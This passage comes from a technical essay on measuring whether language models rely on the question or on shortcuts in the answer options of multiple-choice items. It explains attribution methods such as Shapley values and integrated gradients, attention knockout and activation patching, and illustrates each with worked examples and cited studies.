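Yet the trained judges rarely followed the cue to its new position. In each one, at most 8.4% of the answers that had been at the old stopping point moved to the new one. Most of the other answers that became wrong landed on some other step after the error. A tester who counted only the answers that moved with the cue would have concluded that these judges hardly used it.

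Conflict tests on multiple-choice items can fail in the same way. The cue may have been essential to a model's original answers even if the model's errors don't fall on the cued option. Testers therefore need to measure both the drop in accuracy and the share of answers that follow the cue, and to compare the drop with that of a model that can't use the cue.

The difference between trained and untrained judges also affects which models testers should worry about. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models to tell true answers from false ones. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the wording typical of true answers in the training data, such as negation and hedging. Five of the nine scored below the 50% expected by chance, and the one that used Llama-3.2-3B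 scored 26.7%. It scored 63.4% on pairs with natural wording, so the misleading cues probably explain most of its failure. These are small classifiers trained on flawed data, not language models answering a prompt. A model that has never trained on a benchmark's labels has had less opportunity to learn its cues, but testers often can't be sure that a commercial model has never seen the labels.

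## How can credit for an answer be divided between question and options?

A conflict test shows whether the answer changes when the question does. Attribution methods are meant to put a number on how much each part of the prompt contributed to a particular answer. An invented example with two parts, the question and the options, helps explain what these numbers mean.

Suppose a model chooses option C on a four-option item, and a tester measures the model's probability for C in four versions of the prompt. In the versions without the options, the letters A to D appear with nothing after them.

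| | Blank options | Options shown |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Question shown | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The question alone doesn't help, because even a model that has worked out the answer can't tell which letter goes with it.

### Removal, Shapley values and interaction

The simplest measure of a part's credit is the effect of removing it. Deleting the question lowers the probability of C from 0.90 to 0.60, so the question gets 0.30. Deleting the options lowers it to 0.25, so the options get 0.65. These credits add up to 0.95, but having both parts instead of neither raises the probability by only 0.65, so removal effects are not shares of a total.

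We can divide the credit by starting from the empty prompt and adding the parts one at a time. If the question comes first, it adds nothing and the options then add 0.65. If the options come first, they add 0.35 and the question then adds 0.30. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, is the average of a part's contributions over all possible orders. It gives the question (0 + 0.30)/2 = 0.15 and the options (0.65 + 0.35)/2 = 0.50, which add up to 0.65.

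Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the general formula for a prompt with n parts. If v(S) is the score when the model has only the parts in the set S, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = the sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable parts must get equal shares, and a part that never changes the score must get nothing. If we add two scores, each part's share of the combined score must equal the sum of its shares of the two scores.

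The interaction is the part of the result that depends on having both inputs. Here it is 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.30, because the question adds 0.30 when the options are present and nothing when they are blank. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, which gives the question 0.15. Some newer measures keep the interaction separate and would give 0 for the question alone, 0.35 for the options alone and 0.30 for the combination.

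An interaction can also be negative. On the medical items of Wang and colleagues, text and image together added 5.46 points less than the sum of what each added alone. The Shapley value of the question text was 21.52 points, which is the average of what the text added with the image and without it.

Which number is useful depends on what the tester wants to know. The removal effect of 0.30 predicts what happens if someone deletes the question from this prompt. The Shapley value of 0.15 is the question's share of the total when the joint contribution of question and options is split equally. Using it assumes that an equal split is fair, and it doesn't predict the result of any single deletion.

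For multiple-choice items, that assumption means that the question's Shapley value is always half its removal effect, because the question can't help without the options. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.25 with neither input, 0.25 with either one alone, and 0.90 with both. The question and the options each get 0.325, so the options receive half the credit even though they contain no shortcut that the model can use. The question can get more than half only if the options alone make C less likely than it was with neither input. Giving most of the credit to the options is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

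### How many parts does the prompt have?

Shapley values also depend on how the tester divides up the prompt, even when the model and all its answers stay the same. Suppose we treat the four options as separate parts, and blanking any one of them returns the probability of C to 0.25. All five parts are then needed for the last 0.30, so the question gets 0.30/5 = 0.06 instead of 0.15. If we keep the options together and split the question into nine words, all of them necessary, the last 0.30 is divided between ten parts, and the nine words get 0.03 each, or 0.27 in total.

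The Banzhaf value is an alternative that gives every combination of the other parts equal weight. With two parts it equals the Shapley value, but with three or more they can differ. For example, the probability of the right option on a medical item might rise by 0.60, but only if the model has the text, the image and the options. Each part then has a Shapley value of 0.20. Its Banzhaf value is 0.15, because adding the part helps in only one of the four combinations of the other two. The three Banzhaf values add up to 0.45, less than the full rise of 0.60.

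Testers can calculate either value exactly when a prompt has few parts. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) did this for prompts with four fields, which needs 2⁴ = 16 versions of each prompt. The prompts tested anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to influence an estimate. One prompt included a roulette wheel result of 10 or 65, followed by a question about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The same method would work for a multiple-choice prompt made up of instructions, worked examples, a question and options.

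The results also show that how much credit a field gets depends on what the credit is for. In one of the six models, GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor often raised the estimate while the average Banzhaf value of the anchor field fell. Valencia-Clavijo calculated this average over 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, weighting them equally. If a field makes all 101 answers more probable by the same factor, its Banzhaf value rises but the estimate stays the same. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions without either being wrong.

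Some prompt parts, like a question and its paraphrase, are alternatives that would not normally appear together. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) adjusts the Shapley formula for this by averaging only over prompts in which a part can occur.

### Log-probabilities and mutual information

The example so far divides up a probability, but many studies use its logarithm. On that scale, the effect of removing the question is log₂(0.90/0.60) = 0.58 bits. Others use the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The choice changes how much of the credit goes to the question:

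| Score for option C | Removal effect of the question | Shapley value of the question | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.15 | 23% |
| Log-probability (bits) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 16% |
| Log-odds (natural logarithm) | 1.79 | 0.90 | 27% |

All three scores rise and fall together, but they give different weight to the same change. Going from 0.02 to 0.10 adds only 0.08 in probability but 2.32 bits in log-probability, about four times as many bits as going from 0.60 to 0.90. Averaging log-probabilities over a benchmark may therefore give a lot of weight to items where the option remained unlikely.

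The pointwise mutual information between an answer and some input is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability with the input to its probability without it. In our example, the pointwise mutual information between the question and the answer, given the options, is 0.58 bits. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) used a similar ratio to choose answers. They scored each option separately and used the ratio to try to correct the bias against unusual wording. In their example, the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model is more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list.

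One method divides the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:", and chooses the option with the highest ratio. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. Choosing the most probable option after the neutral phrase alone scored 10.6%, below the 25% expected by chance. The right options tended to be less probable after that phrase than the wrong ones, so the division corrected for this bias against them.

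On HellaSwag, question-free accuracy was 43.5%, well above chance, and dividing by each option's question-free probability lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. One likely reason is that the wording of the right options was a useful cue, which the division removed. Holtzman and colleagues call question-free accuracy a sanity check on whether a model makes good use of the question. It is an early measure similar to choices-only accuracy, except that the model sees only one option at a time.

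### Usable information

Averaging such log ratios over a dataset estimates how much information an input provides about the right answers. Standard information theory counts all the information in a text, even if nobody could extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the plans it describes even though an opponent without the key can't read it. The paper proposes measuring only the information that a given family of models, V, can use.

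Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply this idea to language benchmarks. They train one model on the inputs and another on empty inputs, then compare how much probability each gives to the right answer. For a single example with input x and right answer y, the pointwise usable information is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

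where g′ is the model trained with the input and g is the one trained without it. The result is negative if the input makes the right answer less probable.

To measure what the question adds beyond the options, both models need to have the options. Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define this conditional version, which for our case is

I(question → answer | options) = H(answer | options) − H(answer | question and options).

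Here H is the lowest average of −log₂ p that a model in the family can reach, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If C is the right answer and the two trained models assign it probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90, the item contributes 0.58 bits.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the premise and hypothesis in SNLI, the inference dataset, behave much like the question and options in our example. With BERT, the premise alone provided almost no usable information about the label. The hypothesis alone provided between 0.55 and 0.59 bits, depending on the label, and the two together provided between 1.06 and 1.31. The premise therefore added between 0.51 and 0.72 bits once the model had the hypothesis.

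Like other partial-input baselines, these figures come from separately trained models, so they don't show what a single model relies on. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) replaces the two trained models with two prompts for the same model. This is closer to deleting the question from a prompt, but the result then depends on how the model responds to an unfamiliar prompt.

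Usable information also differs from the credit for a chosen option in that it is always about the right answer. If the model chooses a wrong option because it misunderstood the question, the question may get a lot of credit for that choice while providing negative information about the right answer.

### Integrated gradients

The methods described so far either treat the question as one block or need many extra prompts to divide the credit among its words. Integrated gradients divides the credit among words using the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score changes as each of the numbers that represent a token changes.

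The gradient at the actual input can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the reason the score is 1. A model that is almost certain of its answer can be on a similar flat stretch. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

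IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the score, for example the probability of C, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The method has a property called completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the score at the real input minus the score at the baseline.

Suppose the baseline keeps the options and blanks only the question. For every number that belongs to the options, xᵢ = x′ᵢ, so the first factor in the formula is zero and the options get exactly zero. All the credit goes to the words of the question, and by completeness it adds up to

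F(question, options) − F(blank, options) = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

The tester would measure the same change by blanking the question in the same way and running the model once more, so the total adds no information to the behavioural test. Integrated gradients also divides the 0.30 among the words, which could show, for instance, whether "Z₇" contributed to the answer on the finite-field item. Some words may get positive credit and others negative, so a small total can hide large contributions that cancel out.

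In practice, the sum is approximate because a computer adds up the gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring it within 5% of the true difference. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found much larger errors in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path, and the gradients don't capture these jumps. The median error was 121% of the change in score with 50 points, 47% with 200 points, and 17% with the original choice of sub-networks held fixed. For such a model, the behavioural test measures the total more accurately and takes less computation.

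If the baseline blanks both the question and the options, integrated gradients has to divide the full 0.65 between them. The result now depends on how the model responds to half-faded prompts. Let q and o go from 0 (blank) to 1 (fully present), and suppose that

F = 0.25 + 0.35o + 0.30qo.

This fits all four probabilities in the example, and integrated gradients gives the question 0.15 and the options 0.50, the same as the Shapley values. But F = 0.25 + 0.35o + 0.30q²o fits them equally well, and for this function integrated gradients gives the question 0.20 and the options 0.45. The model behaves the same in both cases on every prompt a person could actually write.

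Sundararajan and colleagues show how far integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

### What should replace the question?

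Every measure in this section compares the real prompt with one where something has taken the question's place. Blank text is only one possibility. With the options fixed, a tester might get results like these, which are again invented:

| Replacement for the question | Probability of C | Credit to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A random question from another item | 0.45 | 0.45 |
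| A paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| A question to which D is the right answer | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The paraphrase shows that the exact wording hardly matters, as we would want from a model that understands the question. In the last row, which compares two meanings, the question gets most of the credit for choosing C over D, so the 0.02 does not show that the model ignores the question.

Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a score that is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. If both inputs are 0 in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If the first is already 1 in the baseline, the second gets all of it. They argue that both results are correct, each for its own comparison.

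When the question is blank, as in any choices-only test, part of the 0.30 drop may be a reaction to a strange prompt. Integrated gradients has this problem at every step, since a half-faded word doesn't correspond to any real text. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which all the numbers representing a word are zero, but they acknowledge that this isn't a valid input. Holtzman and colleagues had a related problem when measuring the probability of an option with nothing before it. The results varied widely, so they put a neutral phrase before the option instead.

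Averaging over real questions that appear with the same options avoids strange prompts. Sarpong and Commey call this average a conditional value. But in most benchmarks each list of options appears with only one question, the original. The average with the question "removed" is then still 0.90, and the removal effect of the question is zero for any model. The removal effect of the options is also zero, because each question appears with only one list of options.

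Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use a middle course for single tokens. They replace a token with every other token in the model's vocabulary and weight each replacement by how probable the model considers it in that place, given the rest of the prompt. The token's score is

A = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token averaged out)].

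A negative score means the response would be more probable, on average, with other tokens in that place. In one case, a prompt labelled a text "Passage", and Llama-3.2-1B gave a confused reply to a question about it. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and when the researchers replaced the label with "Sentence", the reply became more coherent.

This baseline keeps the prompt fairly natural, but it can give almost no credit to a token that the rest of the prompt makes predictable. The same would happen if we extended it to the whole question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, many of the most probable questions would be about renewable resources, and "trees" would still be the answer. The actual question would get little credit even if the model had used it to choose the answer.

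### Stating what the credit is for

With so many choices, a statement such as "the question received 20% of the credit" means little without more detail. Nguyen proposes an "attribution contract" in which researchers specify five things: the score, what they hold fixed, which output they explain, how the model generates it, and which parts of the input can receive credit. In the simplest version of our example, the score is the probability of the letter C, the options stay fixed, the output is that letter, the model answers directly, and only the question can receive credit. Sarpong and Commey include the baseline in their own list of choices to report.

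Nguyen tested how much these choices matter by applying integrated gradients to short answers from the mixture-of-experts model on 120 factual questions. He ranked the prompt tokens three times, by their credit for the generated token's raw score (its logit), its log-probability and its probability. The correlations between the three rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

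Which parts can receive credit matters most when a model writes something before its answer. In the same experiment, the words the model had already written got 29% of the credit for the next word, while the question got 25%. The rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. If a model reasons for several paragraphs before it gives a letter, the question may get very little credit for the letter, because the reasoning already contains what the model took from the question. To measure the question's effect on the whole response, a tester would have to attribute the reasoning and the letter together to the prompt alone.

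### When the options alone are enough

Now change one number in the original example, so that the model gives C a probability of 0.90 from the options alone:

| | Blank options | Options shown |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Question shown | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Removing the question has no effect, so its Shapley value, its Banzhaf value, its interaction with the options and the log ratio are all zero. Integrated gradients, with the options kept in the baseline, gives the question's words credits that add up to zero.

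The answer to the finite-field item is overdetermined. A model that always picks the odd one out could produce this table, and so could one that works out the zeros when it has the question and picks the odd one out only when it doesn't. All these totals come from the same four probabilities, so we can't use them to tell the two models apart. The zero correctly describes the effect of deleting the question, but it doesn't show whether the model used the question when it was there.

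Using the ratio from *Surface Form Competition* to choose the answer would make things worse. Suppose option C has a probability of 0.90 both with and without the question, while option D has a probability of 0.02 from the options alone and 0.04 with the question. The ratio is 1 for C and 2 for D, so the rule could choose D even though its probability with the question is only 0.04.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied a similar problem in which the alternative source is the model's memory. They trained three open models on a set of documents and applied four attribution methods before and after training. Each multiple-choice question came with six supporting passages, three from those documents and three from documents not used in this training. Scores from the three methods that measure changes in the probability of the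 response tended to fall after training, so a low score could mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its content. When the researchers adapted the methods to identify which passages the model had trained on, the best result was 52%, against 50% by chance.

Trinh and colleagues also distinguish between necessity, which is how much accuracy falls without a part, and sufficiency, which is how much accuracy remains with only that part. They divide each by the total gain from the full context. In our original example, the question has a necessity of 0.30/0.65 = 0.46 and a sufficiency of 0, while the options have a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. Using both measures is often useful because a part can be sufficient without being necessary, but it doesn't help with the overdetermined item. The question isn't necessary there because the options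 are enough, and it isn't sufficient because the model can't choose a letter without them.

A conflict test can separate the two models. The test changes the polynomial in the question to x³ + 2x + 3, which makes D the right answer. The model that picks the odd one out still gives C a probability of 0.90, while the one that works out the zeros might give it 0.04. With the changed question as the baseline, the question's credit for the original answer is 0 for the first model and 0.86 for the second. An attribution method that uses this baseline can therefore tell the models apart, but using it already involves running the conflict test.

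The tester can also keep the question the same and remove the cue, for example by changing the other three options to "1, 4", "2, 5" and "3, 6". C no longer stands out for having two numbers, so the first model has to guess, while the second should still choose C. Real models may combine the cue with the algebra, so changing the polynomial might lower the probability of C without changing the chosen letter. Testers should therefore record probabilities as well as answers.

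## What do interventions inside the model show?

A model that works out the zeros in the finite-field item and a model that picks the odd one out can give the same answers with and without the question, but their internal computations must differ. Information about the polynomial may reach the position where the model answers in both cases, but it must reach that position and affect the computation there in the first model, while it makes no difference to the answer in the second. Researchers look for such differences by intervening while a model runs. Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from attending to other tokens, and activation patching copies internal states from one run into another.

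### Blocking attention

Take a prompt that consists of the question about the polynomial, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model's answer comes from the last position, which is the colon. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. In every head, position i gives each token j that it can see a score sᵢⱼ, and the head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

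aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (the sum of exp(sᵢₖ) over all visible tokens k).

The head then collects information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. To find out whether the last position needs to read the question directly, a tester can:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of C, say 0.90.
2. Run it again, but set the last position's scores for all question tokens to minus infinity in some or all layers.
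3. Record the new probability of C.
4. Block an equally long stretch of unimportant text instead, as a control.

Because exp(−∞) is zero, the last position gets nothing from the question tokens in those layers. The other weights grow so that the total is still one. If a head gave 20% of its weight to the question, 50% to the options and 30% to everything else, the options now get 62.5%. A knockout therefore also changes the routes it leaves open, which is one reason to run the control.

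The tester also has to decide how many layers to block. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) used knockouts to study how models answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They blocked nine layers at a time because information still got through when they blocked fewer.

### Routes through other tokens

The question comes before the options, so a model could check each option against the question and store the result in the option's state, which is the list of numbers at its position. The last position would then need information only from the options. Blocking attention from the last position to the question would not change the answer, even though the answer depended on the question.

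Blocking only one route by which a token influences an answer can greatly understate how much the answer depends on that token, as an experiment in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows. The model takes images and text, and its answer depends on one token in the prompt that refers to a shape. When only the final token couldn't read the shape token, the model kept its correct answer in 99.7% of cases. When only the tokens in between couldn't read it, the figure was 90.6%. When no later token could read it, the figure fell to 25.3%. It would have been about 90% if the two effects simply added up, but either route could largely replace the other when only one was blocked.

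Single words in a question can also affect the answer indirectly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contained "not". In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the direct path from "not" to the last position had an effect of only 1.3% on their measure. Most of the influence passed to words like "the capital of" in early layers, then from those words to the last position in the middle layers. These were open-ended questions, but a multiple-choice prompt has even more tokens that can pass information on.

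The order of the prompt matters too. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B yes/no questions about images and blocked the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.2% when the question came after the image, but hardly changed (57.6% to 58.0%) when the question came first. They conclude in the main text that the model computes its answer from the question only when the question comes last. Their evidence supports a narrower claim because, as they explain in the appendix, the question can still reach the answer through the tokens in between. Multiple-choice prompts usually put the question first, so we should expect a null result like this even from a model that makes good use of the question.

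The tester can also block the indirect routes by stopping every later position from attending to the question, in every layer and head. *EXCISE* (2026) does this to single sentences in medical multiple-choice items. If we did the same to the whole question, no option or answer token would receive any information from it. That is almost the same as deleting the question, so the knockout would amount to a more complicated choices-only test.

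Partial knockouts, which block some routes and leave others open, are therefore more informative. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, ran one on 21 text-generating models and four reading and reasoning benchmarks. Each prompt gave a passage, a question and four options, in that order. When they blocked attention from the option tokens to the passage, average accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%, although the last position could still attend to the passage directly.

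Part of that drop probably reflects damage from the knockout, not how much the options need the passage. When Ok and Lee moved the passage to the end of the prompt, the option tokens couldn't contain any information about it, because attention runs only backwards. Accuracy was then 54.54%, about the same as with no passage. The knockout therefore left accuracy about 12 points lower than removing the passage would have. Blocking attention in a trained model creates internal states that did not occur in training, and that alone may cause it to fail.

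### Copying states between runs

Activation patching needs two prompts that lead to different answers. For the finite-field item, we can use the original polynomial and the changed one from the conflict test, for which the answer is D. Only one digit differs, so the tokens of the two prompts line up. The tester then:

1. Runs the changed prompt and saves the state at every position and layer.
2. Runs the original prompt, but at one layer replaces the states of the four options with the saved ones.
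3. Lets the model finish and measures how far its preference has moved from C towards D.
4. Repeats this for other layers and positions.

Researchers usually report the effect as a share of the difference between the two runs:

restoration = (patched score − unpatched score) / (score in the other run − unpatched score).

Suppose the score is the model's preference for D over C, and it is −4 with the original polynomial and 6 with the changed one. If patching the options raises the score from −4 to 1, restoration is 5/10, or 0.5. Restoration is 0 if the copied states made no difference and 1 if they reproduced the whole effect.

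In this experiment, a high value would show that the options' states contain information from the question and that the answer depends on it. A model that always picks the odd one out would answer C both times, so patching would have no difference to restore. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) requires the two prompts to produce different answers. This limits patching when an answer is overdetermined, because if a model answers C with the full prompt and also with only the options, copying states between those two runs can't change the chosen letter, though it might change the model's confidence. As in a conflict test, the tester needs a second question with a different answer. Patching can then show which states change the answer.

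Ok and Lee also used patching, copying the options' states from the prompts with the passage first into the prompts with the passage last. This raised accuracy from 54.54% to 60.49%, closing about 40% of the gap between the two orders. The gain shows more directly than the drop in the knockout that the options' states carried useful information about the passage.

### When does the model choose?

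Early work on multiple-choice answers concentrated on the last position in the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on MMLU. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, the study found "correct letter heads", which attend from the last position to the letter of the right option and make that letter more probable.

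Wiegreffe and colleagues studied smaller open models from three families. They moved the text of the right option from one letter to another, for example from A to B, and copied the last position's state between the two versions, one layer at a time. The choice of letter depended on one to three middle layers, mainly layer 24 of 32 in Olmo 7B Instruct. Because the question was the same in both versions, the experiment shows where the model chooses a letter but can't show whether that choice depends on the question.

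Some attention heads seem to select an option by its content. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found heads in the middle layers of 24 models that match the last position with the line break after one of the options. Disabling such heads reduced accuracy almost to chance. The line break comes after the option's text and usually after the question, so its state can summarise either how well the two fit together or a cue in the option's wording.

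Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied what happens before the last position. They used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 items from ARC-Easy and on simple items that state an object's colour and then ask for it. For each position and layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's state as input, to predict which option the model would choose. In the middle layers, the probe could identify the model's choice right after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer".

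Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters while leaving the options' texts in place. In the finite-field item, "2, 3" would still come third but might now have the letter B. At the end of the options, the probe could still identify the winning option's place in the list but not its letter, while close to the answer position it could identify the letter but not the place. They conclude that the models first select an option by its content and later attach the matching letter.

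Patching supports this account less clearly than the probes do. When the researchers copied the winner information at the end of the options from one run to another, the answer hardly changed. The same patch had a strong effect only at the last token or two before the answer. So the winner is readable early, but the early copy may not control the answer. It may also be only one of several copies, since the patch changed a single position. In another test, the researchers copied the whole state at the line breaks after the two options involved, matching the options by content. This restored between 70% and 102% of the difference in both models, so the states at the ends of the options do influence the answer.

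These results don't show whether the model used the question or only the options to choose its answer. In the colour items, the wrong options are other colours, so the model has to take the answer from the question. In ARC items, many models can find the right option without the question. Wong and colleagues trained their probes on ARC-Easy, and the probes also worked on the colour items. The probes can therefore detect the chosen option whether or not the options alone reveal the answer, and a model that compared the options and picked the odd one out could produce the same probe results.

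The timing still matters for interpreting knockouts. If a model's choice is already fixed by the end of the options, blocking attention from the last position to the question comes too late to affect it.

Putting the question after the options would help to find the source of the early winner signal, because the option tokens' states couldn't then contain anything from the question. If a probe could still identify the right option from those states, the information would have to come from the options alone. The states would be the same as in a choices-only prompt, so the tester could measure how much of the signal appears without any question.

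### What nobody seems to have tested

No published study appears to have blocked the flow of information from the question to the options in an ordinary text-only language model, or compared a model's internal states under full and choices-only prompts. These are the most direct ways to find out how a model that can answer correctly without the question uses it when it is included.

Some studies have run similar experiments. Ok and Lee blocked the route from a passage to the options, but not the route from the question. Kim and colleagues blocked routes from the question, but in video models. The last position received little information directly from the question and much more from the tokens of the right option. In tasks that asked how an object moved or how many objects were moving, information from the video went to the question first and then to the right option. In three other tasks,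 it went mostly straight to the option. So the importance of the route from question to option depends on the task, even within one model.

*StateSwap* (2026) exchanges internal states between two versions of a multiple-choice prompt, both of which contain the question. One version asks for the right option, and the other asks the model to eliminate the wrong ones. *METER* (2026) uses gradients to estimate how much information flows from the question to the chosen option, but it doesn't block anything.

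### A shortcut traced through a small model

The most detailed work on a comparable shortcut, *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), studies a different kind of model. Laya has 421 million parameters and writes no text. It takes a text, a question about it and a list of options, and scores each option in a single pass. Each option consists of a marker token, a short name and a one-sentence description, and its score comes from the model's state at the marker. Attention runs in both directions, so the options can attend to the text that follows them.

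Laya often chooses an option by its name, although the description is supposed to define the option. In a conflict test on 951 questions, Khan and colleagues moved each name to the next option's description. Suppose a customer complains about an invoice and the options are "billing", "technical" and "other". After the swap, "billing" is attached to the description of technical problems and "other" to the description of invoices, so answering "billing" follows the name and answering "other" follows the description. The released version of Laya followed the name in 52.7% of cases and the description in 29.8%. A version that the researchers had trained further on similar questions followed the name in 58.8% and the description in 33.1%.

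Ordinary ablation would not have shown, as the swap did, whether the model usually follows the name or the description when they conflict. With the names in their usual places, deleting every description lowered the further-trained version's accuracy by only 2.6 points, and replacing every name with a letter lowered it by only 1.2 points. Together, these results show that the name and the description point to the same option and that the model can manage with just one of them. Either result alone might suggest that the deleted part hardly matters.

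The researchers then looked for the place where the model reads the names. They took 80 questions from each of four sets of options and stopped each marker from reading its own option's name in four consecutive layers at a time. These are the results for layers 14 to 17 of the encoder's 28, counting from zero, in the further-trained version:

| | No knockout | Names blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the name after a swap | 66.9% | 16.2% |
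| Right with the original names | 90.3% | 90.0% |

The first figure is higher than the 58.8% for all 951 questions because the sample weights the four sets equally, including one about sentiment where the shortcut is very strong. Across all 951 questions, the same knockout reduced the shortcut from 58.8% to 14.5%.

The other results make it unlikely that the shortcut fell simply because the knockout had broken the model. Khan and colleagues used two of the sets of options to choose which components to study and the other two to check the results. On the second pair, the knockout raised the share of answers that followed the description from 23.1% to 77.5%, so most of the affected answers moved to the right option rather than a random one. Blocking the descriptions in the same layers instead raised the shortcut from 75.0% to 90.6%. With the original names, the model stayed accurate after the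 name knockout because the descriptions still supplied the answer.

As controls, Khan and colleagues blocked the routes to the markers from the question, the text and the other options, and also the routes between names and descriptions. None of these blocks changed the shortcut by more than 5.9 points in any window of four layers. The shortcut therefore depends on the direct route from name to marker and doesn't need to pass through the description.

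Patching gave a similar picture. The researchers copied states from the run with the original names into the run with the swapped names and measured how much of the right option's lead returned. These are the restoration values for the two sets of options they used to choose components:

| Copied states | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
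| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Descriptions | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Repairing the names at any layer up to 15 restores most of the answer. Repairing the markers at layer 12 doesn't help, because information from the swapped names still reaches them in the following layers. By layer 20 the relevant information has already moved to the markers, so repairing the names has little effect. Patching and knockout have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the same few layers is stronger evidence than either would be alone.

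### A null result that can't mean independence

In one of the flat controls, Khan and colleagues stopped the markers from reading the text in all 28 layers, and accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%. If we interpreted this the way we might interpret a knockout between the answer position and the question, we would conclude that Laya doesn't use the text.

A model that gets 90% on this sample must be using the text, because the same options appear with many different texts and the text determines which option is right. Random guessing would get about 24%. Information from the text must therefore reach the markers in some other way.

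Information about the text most likely reaches the marker through the options. The tokens of a name or description can attend to the text and store how well it fits, and the marker can then attend to those tokens. The information could also reach the marker in the two layers after the encoder, which mix the states of all tokens and which the knockout didn't cover. These layers don't seem essential, since accuracy was still 89.4% when the researchers skipped them. But the researchers don't report skipping them while also blocking the text, so the route through the options is an inference.

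The same reasoning applies to a multiple-choice question in an ordinary language model. If blocking the direct route from the question to the answer position makes no difference, the model may not be using the question, or its representations of the options may already contain information from the question. We can rule out the first explanation only in Laya's case, because of how the test was designed.

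The choice of layers can also produce a misleading null result. Khan and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before running the experiments, and 9 of the 12 they could score failed. They had expected the markers to read the names early, in layers 0 to 7, but blocking those layers changed the shortcut by at most 0.6 points. If they had tested only those layers, they would have found no sign that the names mattered. They had also expected that stopping the markers from reading the text would reduce accuracy the most, but it didn't reduce accuracy at all. These failures show that expectations can be a poor guide to what to block. The predictions had no independent time stamp, but publishing so many failures makes it less likely that the researchers fitted their account to the results.

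### Attention weights and probes as evidence

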